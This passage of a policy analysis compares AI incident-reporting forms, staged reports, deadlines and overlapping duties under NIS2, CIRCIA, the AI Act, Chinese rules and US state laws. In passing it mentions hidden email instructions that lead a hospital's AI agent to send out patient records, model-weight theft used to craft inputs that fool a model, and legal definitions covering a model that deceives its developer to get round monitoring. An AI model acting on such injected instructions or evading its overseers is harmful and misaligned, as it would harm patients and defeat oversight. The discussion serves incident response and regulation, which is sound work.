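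The product's name and version share one optional field, and the date is also optional. A valid record could therefore describe a serious failure without identifying the product or the day. If six in ten reporters filled in an optional version field, the chance that two reports on the same product would both give its version would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. For three reports, it would be about 22%.

The mandatory link suits a record compiled from news articles, but a hospital reporting its own failure is unlikely to have a link to give. Some of the fixed choices also need work. One option for the AI system's role is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which groups a doctor who trusted a wrong score with a criminal who manipulated it. The list of severity levels includes "incident" twice.

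ETSI's fields for autonomy and critical infrastructure are more useful. The first has four levels, from a system that only supports a person to one that acts with nobody involved. The second lists 15 kinds of infrastructure that an incident may have affected.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting their own version. Garris, the project's editor, explains in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the OECD asked for an international standard and that the working draft has grown to 36 elements, with a target date of October 2027. The draft covers near misses but leaves legislators to decide who must report, when and to whom. Garris wants it to remain compatible with the OECD's framework, so a regulator writing a form now could make later conversion easier by using the OECD's terms where they fit.

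### What security teams need

After a malfunction, an investigator mainly wants to know who was harmed and how the system behaved. A security team also needs to know how the attacker got in and whether the same method would work elsewhere. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes this as a basic difference between the information needs of AI safety and AI security, and lists a separate security record as a third part of the standard.

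The taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues shows what such a record could contain. They say ETSI adopted it as a basis for its standard. In mid-2024 they held 30- to 60-minute calls with twelve experienced practitioners from AI red teaming (testing systems by attacking them), the security industry, AI governance and market oversight. They asked each for a "wish list" and compared the answers with existing databases, model cards and research.

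The result is a pair of linked records, with 17 fields for a vulnerability and 18 for an incident. These are the fields that matter most to a security team:

| Field | What the reporter enters | Experts who suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, so that others can check whether they run it | 3 of 12 |
| Supply chain | Where the data, model weights and code came from | 2 of 12 |
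| Lifecycle stage | Whether the system was, for example, in development, testing or operation | 2 of 12 |
| Affected component | Whether the attack targeted only the model or the wider system | Taken from earlier research |
| Access | Who could reach the model, its inputs and its data | 1 of 12 |
| Defences in place | Security measures, their settings and whether the attacker got round them | 3 of 12 |
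| Intent | Any evidence that someone caused the incident on purpose | 6 of 12 |
| Other systems | Whether the incident could affect them | 3 of 12 |

The number of experts who suggested a field is a poor guide to its value. Only one suggested access, yet that field can show an operator which route to close. At the waterworks where an intruder sends false readings to the chlorine-dosing model, the report might record that the intruder could write to the sensor network but could not reach the model. Other waterworks would then know to secure their sensors first. The entry on defences might add that the false readings passed a check because they were plausible. A separate field for fail-safe measures would record that staff had muted the low-chlorine alarm.

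Two of the taxonomy's authors applied an early version to 16 incidents and revised it. Three authors then tagged five incidents with the improved version, and their answers overlapped by 71% on average, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags used). For example, two people who each choose six tags and have five in common would score 5/7, or about 71%. The three authors disagreed most about types of harm, and also about whether an incident could affect other systems. Five incidents is a very small test. The coders had also helped to write the fields, so a hospital's IT manager would probably do worse without guidance.

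Early reviewers called the taxonomy bureaucratic because it required information that a reporter might not know or want to share outside the company. Bieringer and colleagues reply that a scheme can use a subset of the fields, but it is still an open question which fields should be mandatory. The taxonomy also excludes AI agents and attackers' use of AI, so it does not yet suit incidents like the hospital agent sending out patient records or the intrusion in Monterrey. Bieringer and colleagues are collecting views from another 20 experts to extend it to agents.

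### Entering an attack on a model in CISA's form

CISA introduced a revised web form on 9 November 2026. According to Mascellino, reporters now state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. They describe the attacker's actions in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA expects the better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate.

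None of those four types is specific to AI, but some attacks on models fit them well enough.

| Attack | Closest type | What the type alone would not show |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals a trained model from a power company's server | Hacking techniques | That the stolen file was a model |
| An employee alters the training data for a demand forecast | Insider threat | That forecasts made since then may be wrong |
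| Hidden instructions in an email make a hospital's agent send out records | Social engineering, although the attacker deceived no person | That the target was an AI agent |
| A fraudster adjusts payments until a bank's model accepts them | None fits well | How the attack worked |

The form works best for conventional break-ins and worst for attacks made through the model's ordinary inputs. If a reporter can describe such an attack only in free text, CISA cannot easily count it or compare it with others. ATT&CK mostly covers attacks on ordinary computers and networks, and MITRE catalogues attacks on AI separately in ATLAS.

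CISA could fix most of this by also asking whether, as far as the reporter knows, an AI system was the target, the attacker's tool, both, or neither. Anyone who chose "target" could then pick a method from ATLAS. The question would also help with cases like Monterrey, where the password guessing itself was conventional. CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* already warns that AI can make attacks faster and easier, and the answers would show how often victims notice attackers using it.

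Changing CISA's form could take some time. In an earlier notice about replacing the form, CISA said it needed approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. CISA has not said whether it will use the revised form for mandatory reports under CIRCIA.

### Forms for one sector

General templates rarely include a field for the part of a network or plant that failed. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a 30-field format for sectors such as telecoms and energy. Four of the fields hold information about the submitter that the public would not see. Agarwal works for India's telecoms ministry.

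Agarwal and Nene started from the AI Incident Database and another public archive, AIAAIC. Neither had a field for the application's version, the severity of an incident or its cause, so they added all three. They also wrote sector-specific lists that let an engineer record, for example, whether a failure affected the core network, a base station, a cloud service or a smart meter. An authority could then count failures by type of equipment.

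The lists would need revision before a regulator could rely on them. Regional outages count only as "moderate", so a regional blackout could rank below a "major service degradation". Predictive maintenance is listed as both a type of incident and a cause, so people may enter the same fact twice. The other causes are misconfiguration, a security vulnerability, and human error in design or oversight, none of which fits well when a model's accuracy has drifted.

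The omission is odd because Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, want Indian operators to report drift, among other risks. Their definition of a telecoms AI incident covers degraded service and biased or unpredictable automated decisions, whether or not an attacker caused them. An AI spam filter that blocks legitimate messages could qualify, although India's existing rules on cyberattacks and data breaches would probably not cover it.

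One proposal is for an existing technical body to collect structured reports and keep an anonymised database for regulators and researchers. Removing a company's name may not hide its identity, because India has only a handful of large mobile operators and anyone who remembers a recent outage can guess which one filed the report. The published version would also need to make the date and place less precise. *Proposal for a new work item* (2025), a contribution to the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, may lead to a similar schema for cable networks.

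The Reserve Bank of India's *AI Incident Reporting Form (Indicative Sample)* (2025) is much shorter. A committee proposed it in August 2025 as an annex to the central bank's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI)* (2025). A bank enters when the incident happened, when staff detected it, the use case, the model, any outside vendor, the estimated impact, a preliminary cause and the immediate response. It also describes what the model should have done, what happened instead and how staff found out.

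Someone could probably complete the form in half an hour, and its three questions are better than most prompts in the longer templates. But it has no field for the model's version, and its example answers include "GPT" and "Llama", names that each cover many models. It also has no field for a suspected attacker or the number of customers affected. The bank rates the impact as low, moderate or high, but the form doesn't define these ratings, so two banks could rate the same impact differently.

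### How forms go wrong

A good form has a few fixed choices that anyone can answer and a short description, and the authority's analysts do the finer classification. Descriptions alone are hard to compare. Three hospitals might describe the triage fault as "missed sepsis", "elderly patient waited too long" and "wrong priority score". A person who read all three might see the link, but a search for one phrase would miss the others. Fixed choices are easy to count but lose detail, because all three hospitals could tick "model issue" along with hundreds of unrelated reporters.

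Software can help with that classification, but when Bieringer and colleagues had ChatGPT tag incidents, its agreement with human coders was only about 55%. Newer models would probably do better. The categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories often would make it hard to compare one year with the next. Categories based on the service and the harm should last longer than those based on technology.

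Long forms are hard to complete during a crisis. At three minutes per field, a 36-field form takes nearly two hours, and longer if the reporter has to phone a supplier. The engineer who understands the AI system may also be needed to run the plant without it. Making most fields optional saves time, but reporters may then leave out the version number, so it is better to collect some of the information later.

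A detailed report can also help future attackers. Bieringer and colleagues include fields for the model's weights, the settings of each defence and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a language model. One of their sample answers lists a defence's exact settings and names the kind of attack used, which the defence was not built for. A CSIRT may need all of this, but it should not be stored in a database that dozens of agencies can search. Logs also raise a privacy problem because they may contain patients' records, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data meant to be anonymous.

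Early answers do the most damage in the field for causes. If a waterworks first reports a faulty sensor, its engineers may replace the sensor and stop looking, even if an intruder caused the incident. But leaving causes out of the first report would withhold suspicions that could help other operators. One of the classifications in the AI Incident Database offers a simple solution, which is to have editors mark each cause as "known" or "potential". A form should let the reporter name several suspected causes and mark how certain each one is, and it should keep earlier answers visible when someone corrects them.

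### A report in three stages

The most practical design is a short first notice, an update and a final report under one reference number. Sidhu and colleagues recommend the same general approach, with "known", "estimated" and "unknown" as possible answers. The law sets the deadline for each stage, but the contents should depend on what people can know by then.

The first notice should contain only what an operator needs to tell others quickly.

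| First notice | Reason for the field | Who holds the information | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and a contact who answers day and night | The authority may need to call back | Operator | Immediately |
| Service affected and people without it or at risk | Shows how urgent the event is | Control room, ward or branch | Immediately, as an estimate |
| Time it began and time staff noticed | Shows how long people were exposed | Operator | Detection immediately, start often later |
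| What the AI should have done and what happened instead | Gives others something to recognise | Staff who saw it | Immediately |
| Product, version and provider | Lets the authority connect reports | Operator's inventory, or the provider | Immediately, if the inventory is up to date |
| Degree of autonomy | Shows whether anyone could have stopped the output | Operator | Immediately |
| Fallback in use and how long it can last | Shows whether the operator needs help | Operator | Immediately, as an estimate |
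| Signs of an attacker: yes, no or unknown | Tells the authority whether to involve a CSIRT | Security staff | Often unknown at first |
| Other users at risk: yes, no or unknown | Allows an early warning | Mainly the provider | Often unknown at first |
| Logs saved: yes or no | Prompts staff to keep evidence before they restart anything | Operator and provider | Immediately |

An update adds what the operator and its suppliers learn over the following days. Most of this information depends on the provider, which is another reason to give providers their own reporting duty.

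| Update | Reason for the field | Who holds the information | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected number of people affected, including non-users | First estimates are often wrong | Operator | Within days, though illness may appear later |
| Upstream model, its developer and the cloud host | Reveals a shared cause behind different products | Provider | As soon as the provider checks |
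| Recent changes to the model, data, settings or permissions | A change often explains a new fault | Provider and operator | Within days, if both keep records |
| Access and method of attack, if any | Tells other operators what to secure | Security staff, CSIRT, sometimes the model developer | Days to weeks |
| Defences that failed or worked | Shows which safeguards others can rely on | Security staff and provider | Days to weeks |
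| Suspected causes, each with a level of certainty | Guides the investigation without closing it | Operator and provider | Changes as evidence arrives |
| Customers running the same version, and whether the provider has warned them | Lets the authority check that warnings went out | Provider | Within hours of confirming the version |

The final report is mainly for learning and accountability, so it can take longer to write.

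| Final report | Reason for the field | Who holds the information | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established causes, the evidence for them and causes ruled out | Lets others judge the conclusion | Provider, operator and any investigator | After the investigation, if at all |
| Lifecycle stage at which the weakness began | Shows whether to improve design, testing or operation | Mainly the provider | After the investigation |
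| Total harm, by type | Shows how serious the event was | Operator, and sometimes doctors or insurers | Weeks or months later |
| Dates of service recovery and system repair | Shows how long the fallback had to work | Operator and provider | Once both have happened |
| Whether the weakness could affect other models | Helps developers of similar products | Provider, model developer and researchers | Often uncertain even at the end |
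| Repairs, and the tests that showed they work | Lets the regulator check that the risk has fallen | Provider and operator | After testing |
| A summary fit for publication | Passes the lessons on without secrets | Operator, with the authority's agreement | Last |

A version number helps only if it identifies the software that actually ran. A cloud provider can switch the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the operator may never hear of the change. The operator should therefore also record the exact time of a bad output and any request number, so that the provider can look up which model produced the output.

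Logs should record the AI system's inputs, outputs, version and settings, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend in their monitoring guidelines. For an AI agent, investigators also need the actions it took and the permissions it had. The operator can keep these files on a protected system and send a digital fingerprint with the first notice instead. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and it will no longer match if anyone alters them. The authority can ask for the files later if it needs them.

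The provider may regard the name of its model developer as a trade secret, so a form should let the provider give that name directly to the authority without telling the operator. The authority needs the name to see when different vendors depend on the same model. System prompts, detailed defences and attack instructions belong in a restricted annex that only the CSIRT and a few named officials can open.

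ETSI's four levels are a good start for describing autonomy, but the level in which a person approves each output covers both a nurse who checks every ranking and one who accepts them all without checking. An update could add how often staff changed the output. If they changed 3 of the last 2,000 rankings, either the tool was nearly always right or human approval was a weak safeguard.

A report should have separate questions about other users and about other models. A provider can answer the question about users from its customer list within hours, but the question about models needs judgement, and even the researchers who wrote the security taxonomy disagreed about it. Combining the two would delay a warning that the provider could have sent on the first day.

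An operator and a provider may both report the same event, so the authority should give whoever files first a reference number to pass to the other. It can then read, for example, a hospital's account of its patients alongside the provider's account of the software. For a near miss, the first notice and a few lines on what prevented the harm are usually enough, but the authority can ask for more if several operators describe the same fault.

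## Setting deadlines and avoiding duplicate reports

Each stage of a report needs a deadline, and legislators have chosen very different ones. After the same cyberattack, a water utility might have one hour to report in China, one day in Germany and, once CISA's pending rule takes effect, three days in the US.

### The three parts of a reporting clock

A reporting clock has a starting point, a length and usually some later stages. A shorter time limit can lead to a later report if the clock starts later. The American grid security standards give a utility one hour to report a cyber incident that has compromised or disrupted its control systems, but the hour begins only when the utility determines that the incident meets the definition. A utility that takes four days to decide can still report on time, but it would miss a 72-hour deadline that started when it first reasonably believed an incident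 had occurred.

| Law and event | Clock starts when | First report | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, significant incident | The operator becomes aware | 24 hours | Fuller notification 72 hours after awareness, final report one month after that notification |
| CIRCIA, substantial cyber incident | The operator reasonably believes it has occurred | 72 hours | Updates when substantial new information appears |
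| CIRCIA, ransom payment | The operator pays | 24 hours | Same as above |
| AI Act, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | The provider becomes aware | 2 days | Complete report, no fixed date |
| AI Act, death | The provider becomes aware | 10 days | Complete report, no fixed date |
| AI Act, most other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware | 15 days | Complete report, no fixed date |
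| China, critical infrastructure | The operator discovers an incident in the top three of four grades | 1 hour | Summary within 30 days of dealing with the incident |
| China, most other operators | The operator discovers an incident in the top three of four grades | 4 hours | Summary within 30 days of dealing with the incident |

NIS2's early warning can be very short because the operator mainly states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the operator sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of handling the incident.

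Under CIRCIA, CISA may not require an incident report in less than 72 hours. The law sets no deadline for a final report, but the operator must keep sending updates until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

The AI Act's time limits are maximums, and a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first, but Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so a regulator copying this model should add one.

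China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures have applied since 1 November 2025. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report an incident to its sector authority and the police, and the authority then has half an hour to pass the most serious cases to the national level. The rules count software defects and faults as possible causes, so an AI malfunction could be reportable even without an attacker. The operator must also grade the incident within that first hour, which is difficult because the grade depends partly on money lost and people affected. It can send basic facts first and add the cause later.

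### Speed against accuracy

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments will not harmonise their rules until they work out which decisions each report should inform, because those decisions determine each report's deadline and fields.

The deadline matters most for early warnings. Suppose an attacker uses the same false sensor readings against a different waterworks every 20 hours. If the first victim notices at once and the CSIRT passes on its report immediately, a report sent after one hour reaches the others before the next attack. If the report is sent after 24 hours, one other waterworks has already been attacked, and after 72 hours, a total of three others have.

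But early reports are often wrong. Suppose that for every real attack on an AI system, operators see nine odd outputs that turn out to be harmless, and that a day of checking rules out eight of them. The CSIRT would receive ten reports for each real attack under a one-hour limit and two under a 24-hour limit. Staff who receive nine false alarms for every attack may start to ignore the reports.

The staged report described earlier reduces this conflict, as long as nobody punishes the operator for honest mistakes in the first notice, but it can also produce paperwork. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the European technology industry's trade association, argues that fragmented deadlines force companies to file premature updates. This objection is fair when an update is due on a fixed day and the operator has learned nothing new. Fixed dates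 suit the first notice and the final report, but between them it would be enough to require an update when something important changes.

The AI Act's reporting deadlines are hard to justify as a means of early warning. The faulty triage update described earlier caused about 40 extra dangerous delays a month across forty hospitals, so roughly 20 more patients could wait too long during a 15-day deadline. The duty to report immediately should prevent this, but a provider that prefers to wait can say it is still checking whether its product was responsible. The two-day deadline covers infrastructure disruption only if it is irreversible. The shortest deadline therefore applies where a report can help the original victims least, although it may still protect other users of the same component.

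Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation until it has told the authorities, which gives it a reason to report quickly. The European Commission's draft guidance lists software updates and configuration changes among the possible alterations. A provider that wants to replace a faulty version immediately should therefore inform the authority first, but it does not have to wait for permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair.

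### When an operator becomes aware

When a ransom note appears on a screen, it is easy to tell when an organisation became aware of the incident. Personal data breaches have their own 72-hour reporting limit, which EU data protection authorities count from when the organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. When a model loses accuracy slowly, there may be no particular day on which anyone becomes that certain.

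Suppose a grid company's daily demand forecast is normally wrong by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The model drifts, and the average error rises to 2.25%. On any single day the change is half a standard deviation, which looks like noise. The company can average the errors over *n* days, and if the days are independent, the standard error of that average is 0.5/√*n*. An alarm set *z* standard errors above normal has an even chance of detecting the drift when

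0.25 = *z* × 0.5/√*n*, or *n* = (2*z*)².

With *z* = 2, the company needs 16 days of data. If it checks once every 16 days, it can expect a false alarm about every two years. With *z* = 3, it needs 36 days but would get a false alarm only about once in 70 years. Either setting is defensible, but *z* = 3 delays the date of awareness by almost three weeks. Real forecast errors tend to cluster, for example during a heatwave, so detection would probably take longer.

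People often notice a problem before monitoring software does. Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed about four years of production incidents at one leading provider of generative AI cloud services and found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of them. The study includes only recorded incidents, so it cannot show how many problems went unnoticed. The share reported by people may well be higher at a hospital or waterworks, which has far less monitoring than a large cloud company.

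A nurse's complaint to the IT helpdesk should be able to start the countdown to the reporting deadline. If the countdown began only when the compliance department learned of the problem, an organisation could gain time by passing messages along slowly. But not every complaint about a computer is evidence of an incident, so staff need some time to check.

A regulator can avoid much of the argument over when the reporting clock starts by fixing the starting point in advance. For each AI system that an essential service depends on, the operator would write down the error level that prompts a check. After an alarm at that level or a credible complaint, the operator would have three working days to confirm or rule out a reportable incident. The reporting clock would start when the operator confirmed the incident or when the three days ran out, whichever came first. DORA uses a similar backstop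 for financial firms, with one limit counted from when a firm classifies an incident and another from when it becomes aware of it. The regulator would also have to require monitoring, since an operator without any would never receive an alarm. There is no reason to allow the three days if people have already lost the service or suffered harm.

The European Commission's draft gives a deployer 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer.

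This can leave infrastructure operators with no time to report. Suppose a waterworks discovers at 9:00 on Monday that an AI safety component has caused irreversible damage, and writes to the provider at 9:00 on Tuesday. If the provider hasn't replied by 9:00 on Wednesday, the waterworks has to report in its place. But under Article 73, a deployer's two-day deadline runs from when the deployer itself became aware of the damage, so it expires at that same moment. The waterworks can avoid this by contacting both the provider and the authority on Monday.

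### How Article 73 gives way to sector law

One event can trigger several reporting deadlines. Suppose an intruder manipulates an AI safety component at a power company, destroys a transformer that would take years to replace, and copies customers' records. The company must file three reports under NIS2 and notify the privacy regulator of the data breach. The component's provider, a separate software company, may have to file an initial and a complete report under the AI Act. Together, the two companies could make six filings to three authorities about the same intrusion.

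The exemption in Article 73(9), described earlier, removes some of this overlap by letting some providers with equivalent duties under other EU laws report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The draft guidance seems to contradict itself. It applies the exemption to all AI in the listed infrastructure, but it also treats a severe disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible and an AI system caused it.

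Separating classification from notification resolves most of the tension. The destroyed transformer can be a serious incident even if the provider does not have to report it under the AI Act. The classification still matters because the deployer must inform the provider and the authority of any serious incident it identifies.

What remains is the question of whose other duties count. On the narrower reading supported earlier, which exempts only providers that have an equivalent duty themselves, both parts of the guidance have a use:

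| Provider of the AI component | Who reports the destroyed transformer under NIS2 | Who reports it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The power company, which built the component itself | The power company | Nobody, unless the incident also breached fundamental rights |
| A software company outside NIS2 | The power company | The software company, within two days of becoming aware |
| A software company that NIS2 covers as a managed service provider | The power company, and the software company if the incident was also significant for its own service | Debatable |

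In the last case, the software company's NIS2 duty covers incidents affecting its own service. It is unclear whether that is "equivalent" to a duty to report harm that its product caused at a customer's site. The Commission says it will explain later how the AI Act interacts with sector laws. If the final guidance doesn't settle this, a provider in doubt should send a brief initial report within the two days, since doing so takes someone about an hour and could avoid a fine for failing to report.

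### The EU's single entry point

Article 73(9) does not address overlaps between NIS2, data protection law and the other EU regimes. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under these regimes as part of its Digital Omnibus package. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already become law.

An operator would file its notification on a portal that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build and run. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes ENISA as a technical service provider that would check the notification's format and forward it to the CSIRT or authority that NIS2 designates. *Digital Omnibus package*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the operator could use the same notification to meet its duties under other laws. After the attack on the transformer,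 the power company would enter the basic facts once, and the portal would send them to both the CSIRT and the privacy regulator. The company could add information later for the next stage.

The power company would still have to meet each law's deadline. According to Kennedys, NIS2's triggers, required contents and time limits would stay the same. But the Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 to 96 hours, which would move that deadline further from NIS2's.

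The proposal also leaves out AI Act reports. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, describes AI incident reporting as not yet included, and DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add it. Cost is a weak reason to leave it out, since the Commission estimates that each law added later would cost €500,000, on top of €6 million to build the portal and eight full-time staff. These estimates are in its slides for national governments, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). ENISA would have 18 months to build the portal, or up to 24 if tests found problems.

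Some infrastructure operators nevertheless oppose an EU portal. CENTR (2026), which represents the registries that run national internet domains, supports a single entry point in each country instead. It points out that NIS2 and similar laws mostly supervise a company where it is established, so a registry already reports in one country, wherever its customers are. It argues that an EU portal would mainly benefit companies from outside the EU that may have to report in several member states.

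CENTR also worries that a central portal could weaken trust and security. A registry's staff know the people at their national CSIRT and speak to them several times during an incident, whereas a portal reduces reporting to a single act of compliance. The portal would also attract attackers, and one configuration error could stop reports from the whole EU.

Six governments, including those of France and Germany, made similar points in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They wanted ENISA to run only a website listing where and when organisations should report, with no reports passing through it. They also argued that the EU should align deadlines, templates and definitions before building a portal.

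The Commission has partial answers. According to its slides, the portal could work without storing reports centrally, could connect to existing national platforms, and would preserve direct contact with national authorities. Avoiding central storage would reduce the damage from a data theft, but an outage could still delay reports, so operators would need another way to file. The governments' point about alignment seems stronger, and CENTR concedes that national portals would not fix inconsistent deadlines either.

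CENTR's argument about who benefits does not apply to AI providers. Article 73 requires a provider to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, wherever the provider is established. If the faulty triage update harmed patients in nine countries, the provider would have to report in all nine. AI providers would therefore gain more than most companies from an EU-level portal, yet the proposal does not cover their reports.

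The law is still far from being passed. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and rejected the EU portal. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would instead set up a national entry point, alongside an EU information point and rules meant to make notification more uniform across borders. The Council and the European Parliament cannot start negotiating until the Parliament has its own position. In July, CENTR thought the Parliament was inclined to keep the EU portal. The Parliament's talks have since paused because of divisions within its largest political group, the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv.

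Some of the alignment that the six governments wanted is going ahead anyway. Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2* reports that a group of member states, the Commission and ENISA has agreed on common templates for NIS2 reports. Governments can also combine reporting channels on their own. Luxembourg's comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) describe SERIMA, an open-source platform for several sectors, regulators and laws. Luxembourg plans to use it for NIS2, CER and data protection reports. A country with such a platform could add AI Act reports before December 2027 without waiting for the EU to act.

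### Overlapping rules in the US

American operators have a similar problem, but with many more agencies. Healey cites a federal count of 13 reporting forms and 10 websites. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accepted another agency's form. The count dates from 2023 and leaves out state laws on data breaches.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published newer evidence in September 2026. It came from a three-hour panel in July with six industry representatives, two each from energy, finance and healthcare. In *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, Geller (2026) reports that the panelists identified conflicting and redundant rules that they said made their jobs much harder. According to Ampyx Cyber, most of them said their own sector's requirements conflicted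 with CIRCIA or with the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

The clearest example of duplicate reporting came from finance, where a few participants described reporting one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule, and to the SEC within four business days. Each regime defines a reportable incident differently. Credit unions rarely have publicly traded shares, so few institutions would have to report to all three, but many could have to report to two.

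The SEC's reporting period also starts at a different point, when a company determines that an incident is material to its investors. Reports to the SEC are public, whereas those to CISA are confidential. The two reports should share basic facts where possible, but merging them would be a mistake, because a company may need to warn CISA about an attack days before it can safely disclose it to the public.

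The panel is better evidence of where rules overlap than of how much the overlap costs. GAO chose the participants from organisations that had already commented on CIRCIA or on harmonisation, and all of them represented companies that would benefit from fewer rules. Cooperative and city-owned utilities were not represented. Ampyx Cyber notes that most of the report's findings on energy come from "a few" participants, which GAO defines as one or two people.

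CISA's four online town halls in June included a wider group, and the transcripts are public. Electricity, gas, oil and water organisations also complained there about having to report one incident several times. CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports may not help them much, because the other report must also be due within a substantially similar time and the two agencies must have an agreement. A report due four business days after a company decides an incident is material would be unlikely to qualify.

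A separate GAO review in July counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. It attributed 19 of them to energy, but only two of those, the grid security standards and a Department of Energy form called OE-417, require incident reports. Most of an energy company's overlapping reports therefore come from rules written for other sectors or for all sectors, so energy regulators cannot fix the overlap alone.

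The two energy rules show how agencies can reduce duplication without merging their laws. The rules have different thresholds, but utilities can already use the OE-417 form to submit the report required by the grid standards. If the Department of Energy asked on that form whether an AI system was involved, the answer could reach both sets of recipients without a new deadline or another website.

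## Duties on the developers of AI models

The duties described so far fall mainly on operators and on the providers of the products they use. These groups may not notice problems at the company that trained the underlying model. Many operators can depend on one developer's model, so a single theft or faulty update can put them all at risk before any of them has an incident to report.

The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the clearest example of an incident at a developer that supervisors in critical sectors need to know about. A thief can experiment on a private copy until some input reliably fools it, then use that input against every bank that runs the same model. The developer has no record of the experiments, and each bank sees only the final attack. A financial supervisor who knew of the theft could tell banks to add checks on the model's decisions.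 But the supervisors of banks, hospitals and power companies usually have no authority over the developer, so they depend on someone else to tell them.

Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* describes an attack that reached OpenAI through TanStack, an open-source library. In May 2026, someone used TanStack to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages. The attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the intruder took a limited set of login credentials from some of the company's internal code repositories. A hospital using an OpenAI model could not have detected this from its own systems.

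### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these providers must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities. The definition of a serious incident covers the same four harms as under Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.

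The Act does not set a reporting deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Although signing the code is voluntary, the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance.

| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
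| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If an incident takes ten weeks to resolve, the final report may arrive 130 days after the incident began.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the developer's response, and the developer's recommendations to the authorities. The developer can add the root cause and any related pattern of near misses later. The recommendations could help critical sectors, because a developer could suggest warning grid operators, for example. But the developer does not have to say which sectors use the model, so the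 AI Office might not know whom to warn. According to act legal, the template also lacks a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

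### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that they use essentially the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote its four parts, any one of which is enough:

- someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
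- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

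None of the four parts mentions the loss of an essential service. If a faulty model update disabled triage tools at forty hospitals for a week, the developer would probably not have to report it under any of the three laws, even if patients died, unless someone could show that the developer had lost control of the model.

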